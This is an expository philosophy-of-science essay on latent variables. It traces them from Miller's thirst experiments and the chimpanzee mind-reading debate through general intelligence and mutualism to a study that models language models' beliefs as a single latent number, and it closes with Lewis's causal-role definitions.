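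Both tests also assume that no treatment affects a measure directly. If salt makes rats ill, a defender of the single-state theory can add an arrow from salt to drinking, for a total of seven. The addition may well be right, but each extra arrow lets the theory fit more tables of data. With three extra arrows, the theory no longer has fewer arrows than one without thirst.

Miller's own experiments combined behaviour with physiology, and he used several measures because they could disagree. In a famous case concerning hunger, he and two colleagues reported in 1950 that rats with damage to part of the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, ate more than normal rats but worked less hard for food. Withholding food normally makes rats both eat more and work harder. If a single state accounted for all of this, a rise in it would increase both eating and working, so the damage could not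 raise one and lower the other through that state. This argument depends only on the direction of each effect, so it holds even if the relations are curved. Either the damage affects one of the measures directly, or eating and working depend on different states.

Measures of thirst sometimes agreed. In an experiment published in 1957, Miller and his colleagues gave thirsty rats water either by mouth or through a tube into the stomach. Water through the tube reduced both drinking and bar pressing afterwards, and water by mouth reduced both more. This result is consistent with a single state, but two measures can rank the treatments in the same order without having equal cross-products.

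### Screening off

The cross-products compare average effects, but we can also ask how two responses vary together when the treatment stays the same. In *Black Box Inference* (1998), Elliott Sober, a philosopher at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed an empirical procedure for comparing models with and without a middle variable. He calls such variables "intervening", but he means real states, which MacCorquodale and Meehl would have called hypothetical constructs.

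In *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, Sober (2018) contrasts causal chains with causal forks. In a chain like Skinner's, where a stimulus *S* affects a response *R* through an inner state *I*, data on *S* and *R* alone cannot reveal *I*. In a fork, *I* produces two responses, *R*₁ and *R*₂, and data on both may distinguish this model from one in which *S* produces each response separately.

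The test relies on *screening off*. A middle state screens off its causes from its effects if, once we know the state's value, also knowing the causes doesn't help us predict the effects. It screens off the effects from one another if, once we know its value, also knowing one effect doesn't help us predict another. Sober credits Hans Reichenbach's 1956 work with the principle that correlated events have a common cause which screens them off from each other.

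Suppose a stimulus produces the state on half of all trials. When the state is present, each response has a probability of 0.9, and when it is absent, each has a probability of 0.1. Each response then occurs on half of the trials. Both occur together with a probability of

0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

If the stimulus had produced the two responses independently, the probability of both would have been 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. So the responses are correlated even though the stimulus is the same on every trial. On trials where the state is present, the correlation disappears, because the probability of both responses is 0.9 × 0.9.

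This test has no power if the stimulus always produces the state. The probability of both responses would then be 0.81, the same as for two separate links with a probability of 0.9 each. A correlation is also evidence only of some common cause. A rat that is more alert on some trials might press faster and drink more, whether or not one state of thirst controls both.

In 1998 Sober applied his procedure to two cases. One was *response generalization*, in which training an animal to make one response to a stimulus also makes it more likely to make others. A rat trained to press a bar with its left paw might also press with its right. Training could have strengthened two separate connections, or it could have changed one state on which both responses depend. If there is one state, and the same training changes it more in some rats than in others, the rats that readily use the left paw should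 also readily use the right. If the connections are separate and nothing else links them, knowing how readily one of these rats uses one paw should not help us predict how readily it uses the other.

### What a subordinate chimpanzee believes

The other case was whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, meaning beliefs about what others see, know or want. Brian Hare, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello ran the experiments that dominated the later debate, in which a subordinate chimpanzee competed for food with a dominant one. Dominant chimpanzees do not tolerate subordinates taking their food. Subordinates tended to choose food hidden from the dominant behind an opaque barrier over food in the open, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. They were also more likely to take food if their dominant competitor had not been there when the experimenters hid it, even if a different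 dominant had watched.

Hare and his colleagues concluded that subordinate chimpanzees form beliefs about what the dominant has seen. But each result has a simpler explanation, such as the rule "take food behind opaque barriers". In *Parsimony and Models of Animal Minds* (2009), Sober compares two models of all the experiments. In the first-order model, the chimpanzee has separate beliefs about opaque barriers, transparent barriers and who was present, and each separately affects whether it takes the food. In the second-order model, all these circumstances affect a single belief about whether the dominant saw the food, and this belief affects the choice. The second-order model has the same structure as Miller's diagram of thirst, except that it includes only one kind of response.

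Many animal psychologists would choose the first-order model by default, because they think we should not attribute beliefs about minds if beliefs about physical things will do. Sober thinks they should instead count a theory's adjustable parameters, because the number of parameters matters for prediction. A theory with one sophisticated belief may have fewer parameters than a theory with many simple ones.

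To compare such models, Sober uses the *Akaike Information Criterion*, or AIC, which estimates how well a model fitted to old data will predict new data. A model's score is

log Pr(data | *L*(*M*)) − *k*

where *k* is the number of adjustable parameters in model *M*, and *L*(*M*) is the model with those parameters set to make the data as probable as possible. The model with the higher score should predict better. Extra parameters always allow a fit at least as good, so the question is whether they improve it by more than the penalty.

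Suppose that in one experiment subordinates take food behind a barrier on 68 of 100 trials, and that in another, on 62 of 100 trials, they take food that the dominant did not see being hidden. One model uses a single probability, 0.65, for both experiments, while another uses 0.68 and 0.62. The second probability raises the log-likelihood by about 0.4 but adds a penalty of 1, so the single probability scores better. If the counts were 75 and 55, the log-likelihood would rise by about 4.4, and separate probabilities would score better.

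Sober's first-order model of the chimpanzees has six adjustable probabilities, and his second-order model has two. To score better, the first-order model therefore has to raise the logarithm of the data's probability by more than 4, which means making the data more than about 55 times as probable. Sober does not calculate the scores from the actual experiments, but he shows that the model with a single belief could score better.

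A good AIC score for the model with a single belief does not clearly show that chimpanzees have that belief. AIC estimates predictive accuracy, and Sober emphasizes that a model known to be false can be expected to predict better than one known to be true. The score would therefore be a reason to use the model, but someone like van Fraassen could use it without believing that chimpanzees have the belief. Sober recommends instrumentalism about models but realism about fitted models, since AIC also estimates how close a fitted model is to the truth.

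The comparison also depends on assumptions about the middle state. Researchers observe how often the chimpanzee takes food under each arrangement, but not its beliefs. To estimate how a belief affects the choice, Sober assumes that the belief screens off the arrangement from the choice and that each arrangement always produces the corresponding belief. He sees no other way to estimate this effect.

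### Tunnels and trapdoors

Sober's later proposal in *Ockham's Razors* (2015) uses a fork. He combined two experiments by Alicia Melis and her colleagues, in which chimpanzees could steal food from a human competitor. In one, they overwhelmingly chose to reach through an opaque tunnel rather than a transparent one. In the other, they overwhelmingly chose a quiet trapdoor over a noisy one.

If a chimpanzee has learned two unrelated rules, one about opaque surfaces and one about silence, its success with tunnels should not help us predict its success with trapdoors once we account for the stimuli. If it instead approaches both tasks by thinking about whether the competitor will notice, and has that thought only on some occasions, the two successes should be correlated. Sober therefore suggests giving the same chimpanzee both tasks in quick succession and checking for a correlation. His calculation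 with AIC assumed that the belief follows automatically from the arrangement, but this test requires the belief to vary even when the arrangement stays the same, because otherwise it could not produce the correlation.

Andrews (2016), in *Snipping or Editing?*, argues that this experiment does not separate the two hypotheses. Chimpanzees that reason only about behaviour could still connect sight and sound through the concept of *detection*, in the sense that litmus paper detects acid without having a mind. Their past thefts succeeded when the competitor did not detect them, so both opaque tunnels and quiet trapdoors are good choices. Their performance on the two tasks would therefore be correlated, just as a mind-reader's would. Sober had recognized that linking the two rules this way would make the models indistinguishable, but he thought a pure behaviour-reader would lack the resources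 to link them. Andrews points out that it has had the same experiences as a mind-reader.

If she is right, a positive result would still be evidence against two isolated rules and for a factor common to both tasks. It would not settle whether that factor is a belief about what the competitor notices or about what sort of thing makes the competitor react.

### Whiten and Povinelli on reading minds

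Andrew Whiten and Daniel Povinelli had already disagreed over the same difficulty. In *Chimpanzee Minds*, Povinelli and Vonk (2003) accept that chimpanzees form concepts of regularities in behaviour, but argue that adding that they interpret these regularities in terms of mental states explains nothing more and is no more economical. Their argument became known as the *logical problem*. Chimpanzees cannot see minds, so a mind-reader has to rely on the same postures, head movements and barriers as a behaviour-reader. The mind-reader infers "he sees the food" from these cues and then "he will attack if I take it", while the behaviour-reader predicts the attack directly from the cues. Any cues that let the mind-reader succeed will serve the behaviour-reader equally well, so the experiments cannot distinguish them.

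Whiten (1996), in *When does smart behaviour-reading become mind-reading?*, agrees that mind-reading is not telepathy, but concludes that it is a special kind of behaviour-reading, since it must rest on what others do and on their surroundings. He then asks what makes it special. Andrews attributes to him the view that a chimpanzee reads minds if it uses some intervening variable between what it observes and what it does.

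Whiten discussed this together with thirst, and Sober refers readers to that discussion when he draws his own two models. A psychologist who sees that dry food, salt and deprivation all lead to the same range of behaviour can group them under "thirsty". Similarly, a chimpanzee might group together a competitor's open view, a transparent barrier and the competitor's earlier presence at the hiding place, and expect the same actions in each case. On this view, the chimpanzee itself posits a state in others that lies between these conditions and the actions.

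Povinelli's side later came close to accepting this. Andrews quotes a 2007 paper in which Derek Penn and Povinelli grant that an animal posits a mental-state variable if it treats behaviour patterns that look different, but result from the same cognitive state, as instances of one abstract class. By that standard, a chimpanzee with a unified concept of detection may qualify as well as one with a concept of seeing. Others want evidence that the animal thinks of the variable as mental, which is much harder to get. As Andrews (2005) had noted, the two sides already agreed that chimpanzees use abstract categories to decide how to respond, so the question was whether any of these categories are psychological.

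Another proposed solution is a test by Cecilia Heyes. A chimpanzee wears two pairs of goggles and learns that the red pair is transparent and the blue pair opaque. It then has to decide whether to beg or steal from someone wearing one of the pairs. Since it has never watched anyone else wear them, it apparently has to reason from what it could see when it wore them. Andrews objects that the chimpanzee might have learned only that one can't do things in blue goggles. Penn and Povinelli reply that bumping into things is not enough, because the animal would have to realize that the goggles prevent their wearer from seeing what is going on, whatever the wearer is trying to do.

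Kano and colleagues (2019), in *Great apes use self experience to anticipate*, ran the same kind of test with a barrier instead of goggles. The apes' own experience of what they could see through the barrier affected where they expected a person to search for an object. This is evidence against the explanation that apes use rules learned solely from watching others. They could still have learned a rule from their own difficulties and extended it to others, as Andrews had suggested for the goggles test.

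Clatterbuck (2015), in *Chimpanzee Mindreading and the Value of Parsimonious Mental Models*, argues that Sober's use of model selection does not answer the logical problem, but that one can apply the same criteria to the chimpanzee's own model of behaviour. She asks whether an animal with limited experience would predict others better by attributing mental states to them, and finds an adaptive advantage in doing so. Andrews doubts that counting learned associations favours mind-readers, because a behaviour-reader can also group its associations under one concept.

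Halina (2015), in *Inference and Error in Comparative Psychology*, instead challenges the assumption that a rival hypothesis cancels the evidence if it also fits the data. She holds that data support a hypothesis if they come from a test that could have shown it to be false. She argues that the mind-reading experiments tested mind-reading in this way, but not the behaviour-reading alternatives, which critics fitted to the results. Her argument favours mind-reading, though it will not persuade anyone who thinks a behaviour-reader would have made all the same choices. Povinelli (2020), in *Can comparative psychology crack its toughest nut?*, still considered the field stuck in "intractable, and largely unacknowledged, conceptual problems".

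### One state for every cause and every measure

The thirst and mind-reading cases both require uniformity within a system. Every cause must act through the same state, and every measure must reflect it. If salt affects drinking by another route, or if eating and working depend on different things, one name covers more than one state. Under Sober's procedure, whatever the causes leave undetermined about the state should also show up in all its effects together.

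The state need not be simple. Physiologists distinguish two conditions that make an animal drink, a loss of water from its cells and a loss of blood volume. An injection of salt causes only the first. Suppose that pressing, drinking and tolerance of quinine all depend on the sum of the two. The table would then pass the cross-product test, since every treatment would affect the measures only by changing this sum. We could call the sum "thirst" and predict all nine results from it. But if we added a measure that responded only to lost blood volume, such as a preference for salty water, the enlarged table would fail the test, revealing two states that the original measures could not distinguish.

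Passing the tests also does not show that different animals are alike. Hare and his colleagues pooled the choices of several chimpanzees, and a single probability can fit such a pool even if some animals reason about what the dominant saw and others follow separate rules. In a food-sharing experiment by Keith Jensen and colleagues, the pooled results indicated that chimpanzees are indifferent to others, but two of the six showed possible signs of altruism. Sober answers that one model may be best for predicting the group and another for predicting each animal. If a posited state is supposed to exist inside individuals, researchers therefore have to test each animal separately before a common name for the animals' states means more than a similar average. Psychologists who study human intelligence face this problem on a larger scale, because they usually infer a single latent variable from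 differences between people.

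## Intelligence tests, language models' answers and the single latent variable

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when one test asks for the meanings of words and another for the next shape in a row. Psychologists call these correlations the *positive manifold*. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman attributed them to a single quantity, general intelligence or *g*, which he came to think of as a kind of mental energy. *g* is a *latent variable*, a quantity in a model's equations that researchers can only estimate from other data, in this case test scores.

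### The one-factor model

In the simplest latent variable model, person *i*'s score on test *j* is

*X*ᵢⱼ = *m*ⱼ + *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *e*ᵢⱼ

where *θ*ᵢ is the person's position on the latent variable, or factor, with the population average set at 0. The constant *m*ⱼ is the average score on the test, and the *loading* *λ*ⱼ is the number of points that each unit of *θ* adds. The remainder *e*ᵢⱼ covers luck and anything else that affects only this test. The Dutch psychologist Denny Borsboom, in *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*, points out that this is an ordinary regression in which nobody has measured the predictor. No single test can therefore confirm or refute the equation, but it restricts the correlations among several tests.

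Suppose we rescale *θ* and every score to have a standard deviation of 1, and suppose the remainders are unrelated to *θ* and to one another. Any two tests then have only *θ* in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. If the loadings of vocabulary, arithmetic, puzzles and memory are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, vocabulary and arithmetic correlate at 0.72, and puzzles and memory at 0.42. The cross-product test for thirst therefore also works for correlations. Multiplying 0.72 by 0.42 gives 0.3024, and so does multiplying the correlations of vocabulary with puzzles (0.63) and arithmetic with memory (0.48).

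The assumption that the remainders are unrelated is called *local independence*. It means, for example, that among people with the same *θ*, the vocabulary score does not help predict the arithmetic score.

For questions that people get either right or wrong, psychologists usually replace the straight line with a curve. If *P* is the probability of a right answer,

ln(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = *b* + *aθ*

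The left side is the *logit* of *P*, the logarithm of the odds of a right answer. With *b* = 0 and *a* = 1, someone at *θ* = 0 has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and someone at *θ* = 2 has about an 88% chance.

Data can fit such a model even when no ability produced them. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) describes an earlier demonstration in which people toss coins and a researcher scores the tosses as answers to test questions. The results fit the *Rasch model*, the version of the curve in which every question has the same *a*, because one can give everyone the same *θ*. A good fit also doesn't show what sort of variable *θ* is. The five factors that many psychologists use to describe personality imply the same correlations as a suitable division of people into six types, so we can't tell from the correlations whether people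 differ in degree or in kind.

### Measurement invariance

To compare people by their scores, psychologists also need *measurement invariance*, meaning that the same equation relates *θ* to the score in every group or at every time. Suppose an arithmetic test consists of word problems, and people still learning the language score five points below native speakers with the same *θ*. Then *m* differs between the groups, and equal scores don't indicate equal positions on *θ*. If each unit of *θ* also adds fewer points for the learners, the loading differs too.

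Psychologists usually test for invariance by checking whether the loadings are equal. Peter Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, considers this too strict for measurements that follow something over time. Radar stations can track aeroplanes using a model in which each plane is a factor and its reflected signal at each station gives the loadings. These loadings change continuously as the planes move, even though the planes themselves stay the same. Equal loadings also don't guarantee that *θ* is the same sort of thing in everyone, since a loading is only the number of points that go with a unit of *θ*.

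### Why the model needs something real

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that psychologists who use these models are committed to realism about latent variables. Intelligence researchers assume that a person's answers depend on *θ*. Sociologists, by contrast, calculate socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise improves someone's status but is not caused by it. Status calculated this way is an intervening variable in MacCorquodale and Meehl's sense.

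If intelligence were likewise just a weighted sum of scores, a test made up of questions 1 and 2 would measure one quantity and a test of questions 2 and 3 would measure another. It would then make no sense to claim, as the one-factor model does, that all three questions measure the same thing. Borsboom and colleagues also appeal to the possibility of error. If John outscores Jane, psychologists conclude that he probably has the higher *θ*, but they allow that he may have been lucky. They can be wrong only if there is a fact about which of the two has the higher *θ*. *The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) later argued that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores.

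### Differences between people and states within a person

Such variations might be differences between people or changes within one person, but data from a single round of testing show only differences between people. Suppose John is two standard deviations below the average, and the model gives people at his level a 70% chance of answering "2 + 2" correctly. This could mean that John would be right on 70% of independent attempts, or that 70% of the people at his level are always right and the other 30% never are. To find out, researchers would have to ask John the same question many times and wipe his memory after each attempt. The assumption that each person's own chances match the proportions in the group is called *local homogeneity*, and it does not follow from the rest of the model.

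Borsboom and colleagues therefore accept that differences in intelligence between groups of people can cause differences in their average scores, but they reject the claim that Einstein's intelligence caused his answers. In the standard model each person has one fixed value of *θ*, and something that never varies cannot covary with anything. They think the claim that Einstein would have scored lower if he had been less intelligent makes sense to us only as a comparison between him and somebody else, such as John. By contrast, we know how to make Einstein taller. In platform shoes he can reach the same shelves as a taller person, so height has the same effect within a person as between people, but nobody has shown this for intelligence.

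They also imagine Einstein completing the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8. He reads the numbers, holds them in working memory, tries several rules, notices that each number is the sum of the two before it and writes 13. General intelligence is not one of these steps. The example is weaker than they suggest, because *g* might be something, such as the speed of the brain, that affects every step without being one of them. But psychologists have proposed speed, memory capacity and brain size without agreeing on any of them as the single cause. John might also fail a problem because he loses track of a series, while his equally intelligent nephew Peter fails it because he can't rotate shapes in his mind. "Low intelligence" would then refer to different conditions in the two men.

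On this view, a factor that distinguishes people need not exist as a state within each person. Borsboom and colleagues suggest that it may be a property of the population, much as the spread of incomes is a property of a country and not of any inhabitant. In 2015 the philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. In his comment *What is causal about individual differences?*, Borsboom credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

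### Molenaar's ergodicity condition

Ann averages 50 points on both a vocabulary test and an arithmetic test, Ben averages 70 and Cara 90. Each week, they each practise one subject and neglect the other, so one score rises by five points and the other falls by five. In any week, those who are better at vocabulary are also better at arithmetic, but each person's two scores always move in opposite directions. A factor that raises both scores together describes the differences among the three people, but not how any one of them changes from week to week.

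Molenaar used a theorem about *ergodic* processes to state when results about differences between people also hold for changes within each person. For normally distributed measurements, this requires two conditions. First, the process must be stable over time, with no trends or cycles, and the relation between two measurements must depend only on the time between them. Second, every person must follow exactly the same model, with the same number of factors and the same loadings. Learning and development violate the first condition because they change people.

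A model fitted to many people at once may not reveal that the people differ. In simulations that Borsboom and colleagues describe, Molenaar and his co-workers gave one simulated person a single factor, another two factors, and so on. A model with only one or two factors still had an excellent fit to the data from any one occasion, even when most of the individuals had a different structure. Studies that followed real people's personalities over time also found structures within individuals that differed from the structures between people. For some states, such as mood or arousal, the structures within and between people may well match, but researchers have to show this by measuring individuals repeatedly.

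### The same correlations with no common cause

Even between people, the positive manifold need not come from a single cause. In 2006, van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, compared the mind to a lake. In some lakes the water, the plants and the fish may all be in good condition because they help one another, without any single quantity that makes a lake good. Similarly, a better memory helps a child develop better strategies for solving problems, and better strategies make memory more efficient. In their *mutualism* model, each mental process *x*ᵢ grows according to

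d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *a*ᵢ*x*ᵢ(1 − *x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ) + *a*ᵢ Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ*x*ᵢ/*K*ᵢ

where the sum covers all the other processes. With the first term alone, the process would grow at a rate set by *a*ᵢ and level off at *K*ᵢ, a limit due to resources such as the size of a neural system. In the second term, *M*ᵢⱼ is the amount of help that process *i* gets from process *j*. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, and cancelling the common factors leaves

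*x*ᵢ = *K*ᵢ + Σⱼ *M*ᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ

In an example with only two processes, memory and language, *M* = 0.5 in both directions. A child's limit for each process is either 3 or 6, and the four combinations are equally common, so the limits are uncorrelated.

| Limits (memory, language) | Final levels (memory, language) |
|---|---|
| 3, 3 | 6, 6 |
| 6, 3 | 10, 8 |
| 3, 6 | 8, 10 |
| 6, 6 | 12, 12 |

A higher limit for memory raises memory by 4 and language by 2. Across the four kinds of children, the final levels of memory and language correlate at 0.8, although nothing in the model corresponds to *g*.

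van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 processes, uncorrelated limits and *M* = 0.05 throughout. The final levels correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well. In another simulation, the processes gave one another no help, but their limits correlated at 0.5, as they would if *g* affected them all. The results looked almost the same. When all the *M*s are equal, the mutualism model and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same correlations, so no amount of such data could decide between them. They still describe individuals differently. With mutualism, one person may do well because of good resources for memory and another because of good resources for language.

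Other evidence does not clearly favour mutualism. Both simulations can reproduce the finding that test scores in the first three years of life hardly predict scores at 18. Tests with high loadings on *g* also tend to have high heritability. To reproduce this with the mutualism model, van der Maas and colleagues had to let the genetic influences on different resources correlate slightly, and they concede that such correlations undermine the model's idea. An intervention would distinguish better between mutualism and *g*. According to the mutualism equation, improving only a young child's memory should later improve the child's other abilities, whereas if *g* is the only thing the tests have in common, a change that bypasses *g* should improve memory alone.

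### A language model's belief as one number

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), the economist Alex Smolin and the computer scientist Bryan Wilder use a one-factor model to test whether a single latent number *z*, between 0 and 1, can predict everything a language model does about a given yes-or-no question. If it can, they interpret *z* as the language model's degree of belief that the answer is yes. Cases take the place of people, and prompts take the place of tests. Smolin and Wilder fitted the equations separately for each language model, so *z* measures differences between cases within one language model, not differences between language models. The objection that a person's intelligence is constant therefore does not apply.

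There were 500 cases in each of three domains. In the medical domain, the language model reads a patient's profile, and the question is whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the second domain, it reads the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is secretly a werewolf, and the question is whether a particular player is one. In the third, it reads about two conditions in a social science experiment, and the question is which produced the higher average result.

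For every case, Smolin and Wilder collected 16 outputs from each of nine language models. Three were judgements of probability, given as a number, a choice among five ranges and a rating from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 were decisions. For one, they just asked the model what to do, for example whether to screen the patient. For the other 12, they combined four levels of caution with three framings. At one level, they told the model to screen if the probability of disease, *p*, is at least 20%, offered it a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 otherwise, and asked it to decide on screening when missing an illness is four times as bad as a needless test. Someone who maximises expected points should take the bet if 4*p* > 1 − *p*, which means *p* > 20%, so the three framings call for the same decision.

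The equation for a decision is the curve for right and wrong answers, with logit(*z*) in place of *θ*:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α* + *β* logit(*z*), with *β* > 0

The language model is more likely to say yes than no when logit(*z*) is above −*α*/*β*. If *β* is 2 and this threshold is at *z* = 0.2, the language model says yes about 94% of the time when *z* is 0.5 and about 4% of the time when *z* is 0.05. A larger *β* makes the shift from no to yes more abrupt. The reported probability follows a Beta(*zφ*, (1 − *z*)*φ*) distribution, which is bell-like or skewed. Its average is *z*, and a larger *φ* keeps the reports closer to that average. This gives *z* a scale, since *z* = 0.3 means that the language model's reports average 30%.

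Smolin and Wilder estimated the curves from most of the cases and tested them on a held-out fifth. For each new case, they inferred *z* from the three probability judgements to predict the 13 decisions, or from the decisions to predict the judgements. They scored the predictions by *concordance*, the share of pairs of cases that a prediction puts in the right order. Guessing gives 0.5. For the most capable language models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60% to 90% of the variance in the models' outputs. Concordance was much lower for less capable models. For the best models, predictions from the reported probability alone achieved over 90% of the above-chance performance of predictions from all the other outputs together.

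A harder test involves prompts of a kind that the observer has never seen. For this, Smolin and Wilder used one equation for every framing:

logit Pr(yes | *z*) = *α* + *β*[logit(*z*) − logit(*τ*)]

where *τ* is the threshold that the instructions imply, such as 20%. They fitted *α* and *β* on two framings and predicted the third, fitted them on two domains and predicted the third, and then did both at once. For the most capable language models, concordance stayed close to 1 and the predictions still accounted for roughly 60% to 80% of the variance. Weaker ones lost much more accuracy. Their decisions did rise with *z*, but the threshold shifted with the framing, and they often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent rule. Smolin and Wilder note that aversion to risk could explain this, so it need not be irrational.

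They also tried giving each case two latent numbers instead of one. This hardly changed the predictions for any of the nine language models in any domain, and neither did replacing the logistic curves with more flexible rising ones. This is evidence against a second belief or disposition behind these 16 outputs, but one would have been hard to detect, because all the outputs concern one question about the case and 12 are variations on a single decision. Similarly, two states involved in thirst can look like one until someone adds a measure that responds to only one of them.

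### How one number can encode anything

Smolin and Wilder warn that if the links between *z* and the outputs can take any form, a single number can encode arbitrary behaviour. If we write 1 for yes and 0 for no, a language model's 13 decisions about one patient might be 1011001110100, which we can turn into the number 0.1011001110100. If the link for the fifth decision is "read the fifth decimal digit", and likewise for the others, this number reproduces all 13 decisions. The same method works for any of the 8,192 possible patterns, even if the language model answered by tossing coins. The number is then only a list of the decisions, and a small increase in it may change some of them from yes to no and others from no to yes.

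The requirement that *β* be positive rules this out, because a higher *z* then makes every yes more likely. Without randomness, each decision would switch from no to yes at one value of *z*. The 13 switches would divide the scale into at most 14 intervals, so at most 14 of the 8,192 patterns could occur. If the language model recommended screening one patient under the 20% rule but not under the 5% rule, it could not do the opposite for another patient. With randomness, the other patterns can occur but are unlikely.

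The reason for this restriction comes from decision theory. Anyone who roughly maximises expected utility should be more willing to bet on something the more they believe it. In a post about this research, Wilder adds that we can make sense of any behaviour by attributing strange enough beliefs and preferences. He concludes that predictability is not enough for belief, and that we need some standard of how a rational agent's beliefs and actions fit together. That standard also requires *z* to contain everything the language model's decisions reveal about the true answer. Smolin and Wilder found that the decisions of highly capable models contained little information about the true answer beyond what was already in *z*.

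### Sixteen separate runs

Each prompt is a separate query, so the 16 outputs come from 16 separate runs of the network. The runs share the text of the case and the network's weights, the numbers set during training. The network may form the same estimate of the patient's risk in every run and then apply the prompt's instructions to it. Or each prompt may trigger its own weighing of age, diabetes and blood pressure. If those weighings were similar, the outputs would still rise and fall together from patient to patient, and one number per patient would predict all 16.

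One of Smolin and Wilder's experiments kept the case fixed and varied the reasoning, much as Sober's test for chimpanzees requires the belief to vary while the arrangement stays the same. They had two language models write five passages of reasoning about each of 30 cases per domain, then collected five probability reports after each passage. Differences between the passages accounted for about half of the variation in the reports on the same case. Outputs that followed the same passage also generally predicted one another better than outputs that followed different ones.

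The case was the same throughout, so it cannot explain these differences. The reasoning varied, but it is text that anyone can read. The results show that the reasoning influences many outputs in a similar way, but not whether it does so through a single inner state. They also make it less clear whose belief *z* describes. If the same network reaches different estimates in different conversations, a belief may belong to the network together with a particular text. However, a passage from another conversation still predicted the outputs to some extent.

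### A pattern or a state

Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher, argued in "Real Patterns" (1991) that beliefs can be real without being separate things inside the head. He held that a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing all of it. For example, we can describe a picture of 900 black and white dots in regular stripes, with nine dots the wrong colour, by giving the width of the stripes and the nine exceptions. Anyone who fails to see the stripes has missed something that is there. For Dennett, beliefs are patterns in behaviour that we can see when we treat a system as a rational agent and ask what it ought to believe and do.

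*z* meets this standard for the most capable language models, since one number per case and a few dozen constants predict much of what they do. The coin tosses fit the Rasch model but don't meet the standard, because knowing how some of a person's tosses came out doesn't help predict the others.

*Interpretationism* about belief is a closely related view. Smolin and Wilder quote a definition by the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if we can predict its actions well enough by supposing that it is rational and has them. For an interpretationist who accepts the results for kidney patients, there is no further question about whether the language model really has beliefs about those patients. Smolin and Wilder do not go this far. They say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that language models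 believe anything.

The argument from error that Borsboom and colleagues used for intelligence seems to count against this view, since we can be wrong about *z* only if it has a true value. But an interpretationist can allow for error by taking the true value to be the one that best fits the whole pattern of responses. An estimate from 15 outputs may be wrong about how the language model would respond to hundreds of other prompts, just as someone who sees only a corner of the picture may be wrong about the stripes.

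A realist can also argue that a pattern in behaviour needs an explanation. Borsboom and colleagues object that instrumentalists can't explain why their predictions work, and the simulations of intelligence show why one might want such an explanation. A common cause produces the same pattern of scores as sixteen processes that strengthen one another, but the two would respond differently to training in a single skill, so someone who knows only the pattern can't predict what the training would do.

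For language models, the corresponding intervention is to change something inside the network while it processes a description of a patient. If *z* is a state that all the outputs draw on, changing it should shift the reported probability, the bets and the screening decisions together, by the amounts that the fitted curves imply. If the reported probability changed but the bets did not, the network would have at least two states where the pattern suggested one. Smolin and Wilder studied only outputs and leave open whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Other researchers have tried to find such states in activations.

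Even a successful intervention on one network would not show that another network has the same kind of state. One network might calculate a patient's risk from age and illnesses, while another compares the patient with similar patients in its training data, and both could produce the same curves. An interpretationist would say that both networks have the same belief. A realist who identifies the belief with whatever produces the outputs has to decide whether two such different mechanisms can count as the same belief.

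## Pain, jade and inner states that differ in make-up

Since the 1960s, philosophers of mind have discussed whether two different mechanisms can count as the same mental state, usually with pain as the example. Humans and octopuses both pull away from things that injure them, but most of an octopus's nerve cells are in its arms, and its last common ancestor with humans lived more than 500 million years ago. Defining pain as a particular state of the human brain would probably mean that octopuses never feel it, while defining it as only a way of behaving would mean that an actor who pretends to be hurt is in pain. David Lewis avoided both results by defining pain as the inner state with certain causes and effects, whatever its make-up.

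### Lewis's definition by causal role

Lewis (1970) argued in *How to Define Theoretical Terms* that scientists define new terms by introducing them in a theory. *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (1972) illustrates this with a detective who tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. He says, for example, that X had been Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda and that Y set a time bomb in the attic. The guests have never heard these names, but they can follow the story. If it turns out to be true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, then X is Plum. This follows from the way the detective used "X", so the guests don't have to adopt it as an extra hypothesis for convenience.

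We can treat pain in the same way. The first step is to write down the theory that contains the new terms. A toy theory might have three sentences:

1. Injury causes pain.
2. Pain causes distress.
3. Pain makes an animal pull away, and distress makes it avoid the place afterwards.

The new terms are "pain" and "distress". The others are terms that we already understood. The next step is to join the sentences together and replace each new term with a variable:

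Injury causes *x*, *x* causes *y*, *x* makes an animal pull away, and *y* makes it avoid the place afterwards.

We can call this formula *T*[*x*, *y*]. The Ramsey sentence, which came up with habit strength, says that at least one pair of states satisfies it. Lewis's last step is to say that exactly one pair does, and to let the new terms name its members:

(pain, distress) = the one pair (*x*, *y*) such that *T*[*x*, *y*]

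The definition identifies pain partly as a cause of distress, and distress as an effect of pain, but it is not circular because neither word appears on its right-hand side.

Suppose physiologists discover that injury to a human sets off activity in circuit A, which makes the muscles pull away and excites circuit B, and that activity in B makes the person avoid the place. If no other pair of states does this, pain in humans is activity in A, because pain is by definition the state that fills the role and, according to the physiology, activity in A is that state. Lewis argued that anyone who accepts the definition and the physiology must therefore accept the identification. Many philosophers had thought that scientists add such identifications to their theories for the sake of simplicity.

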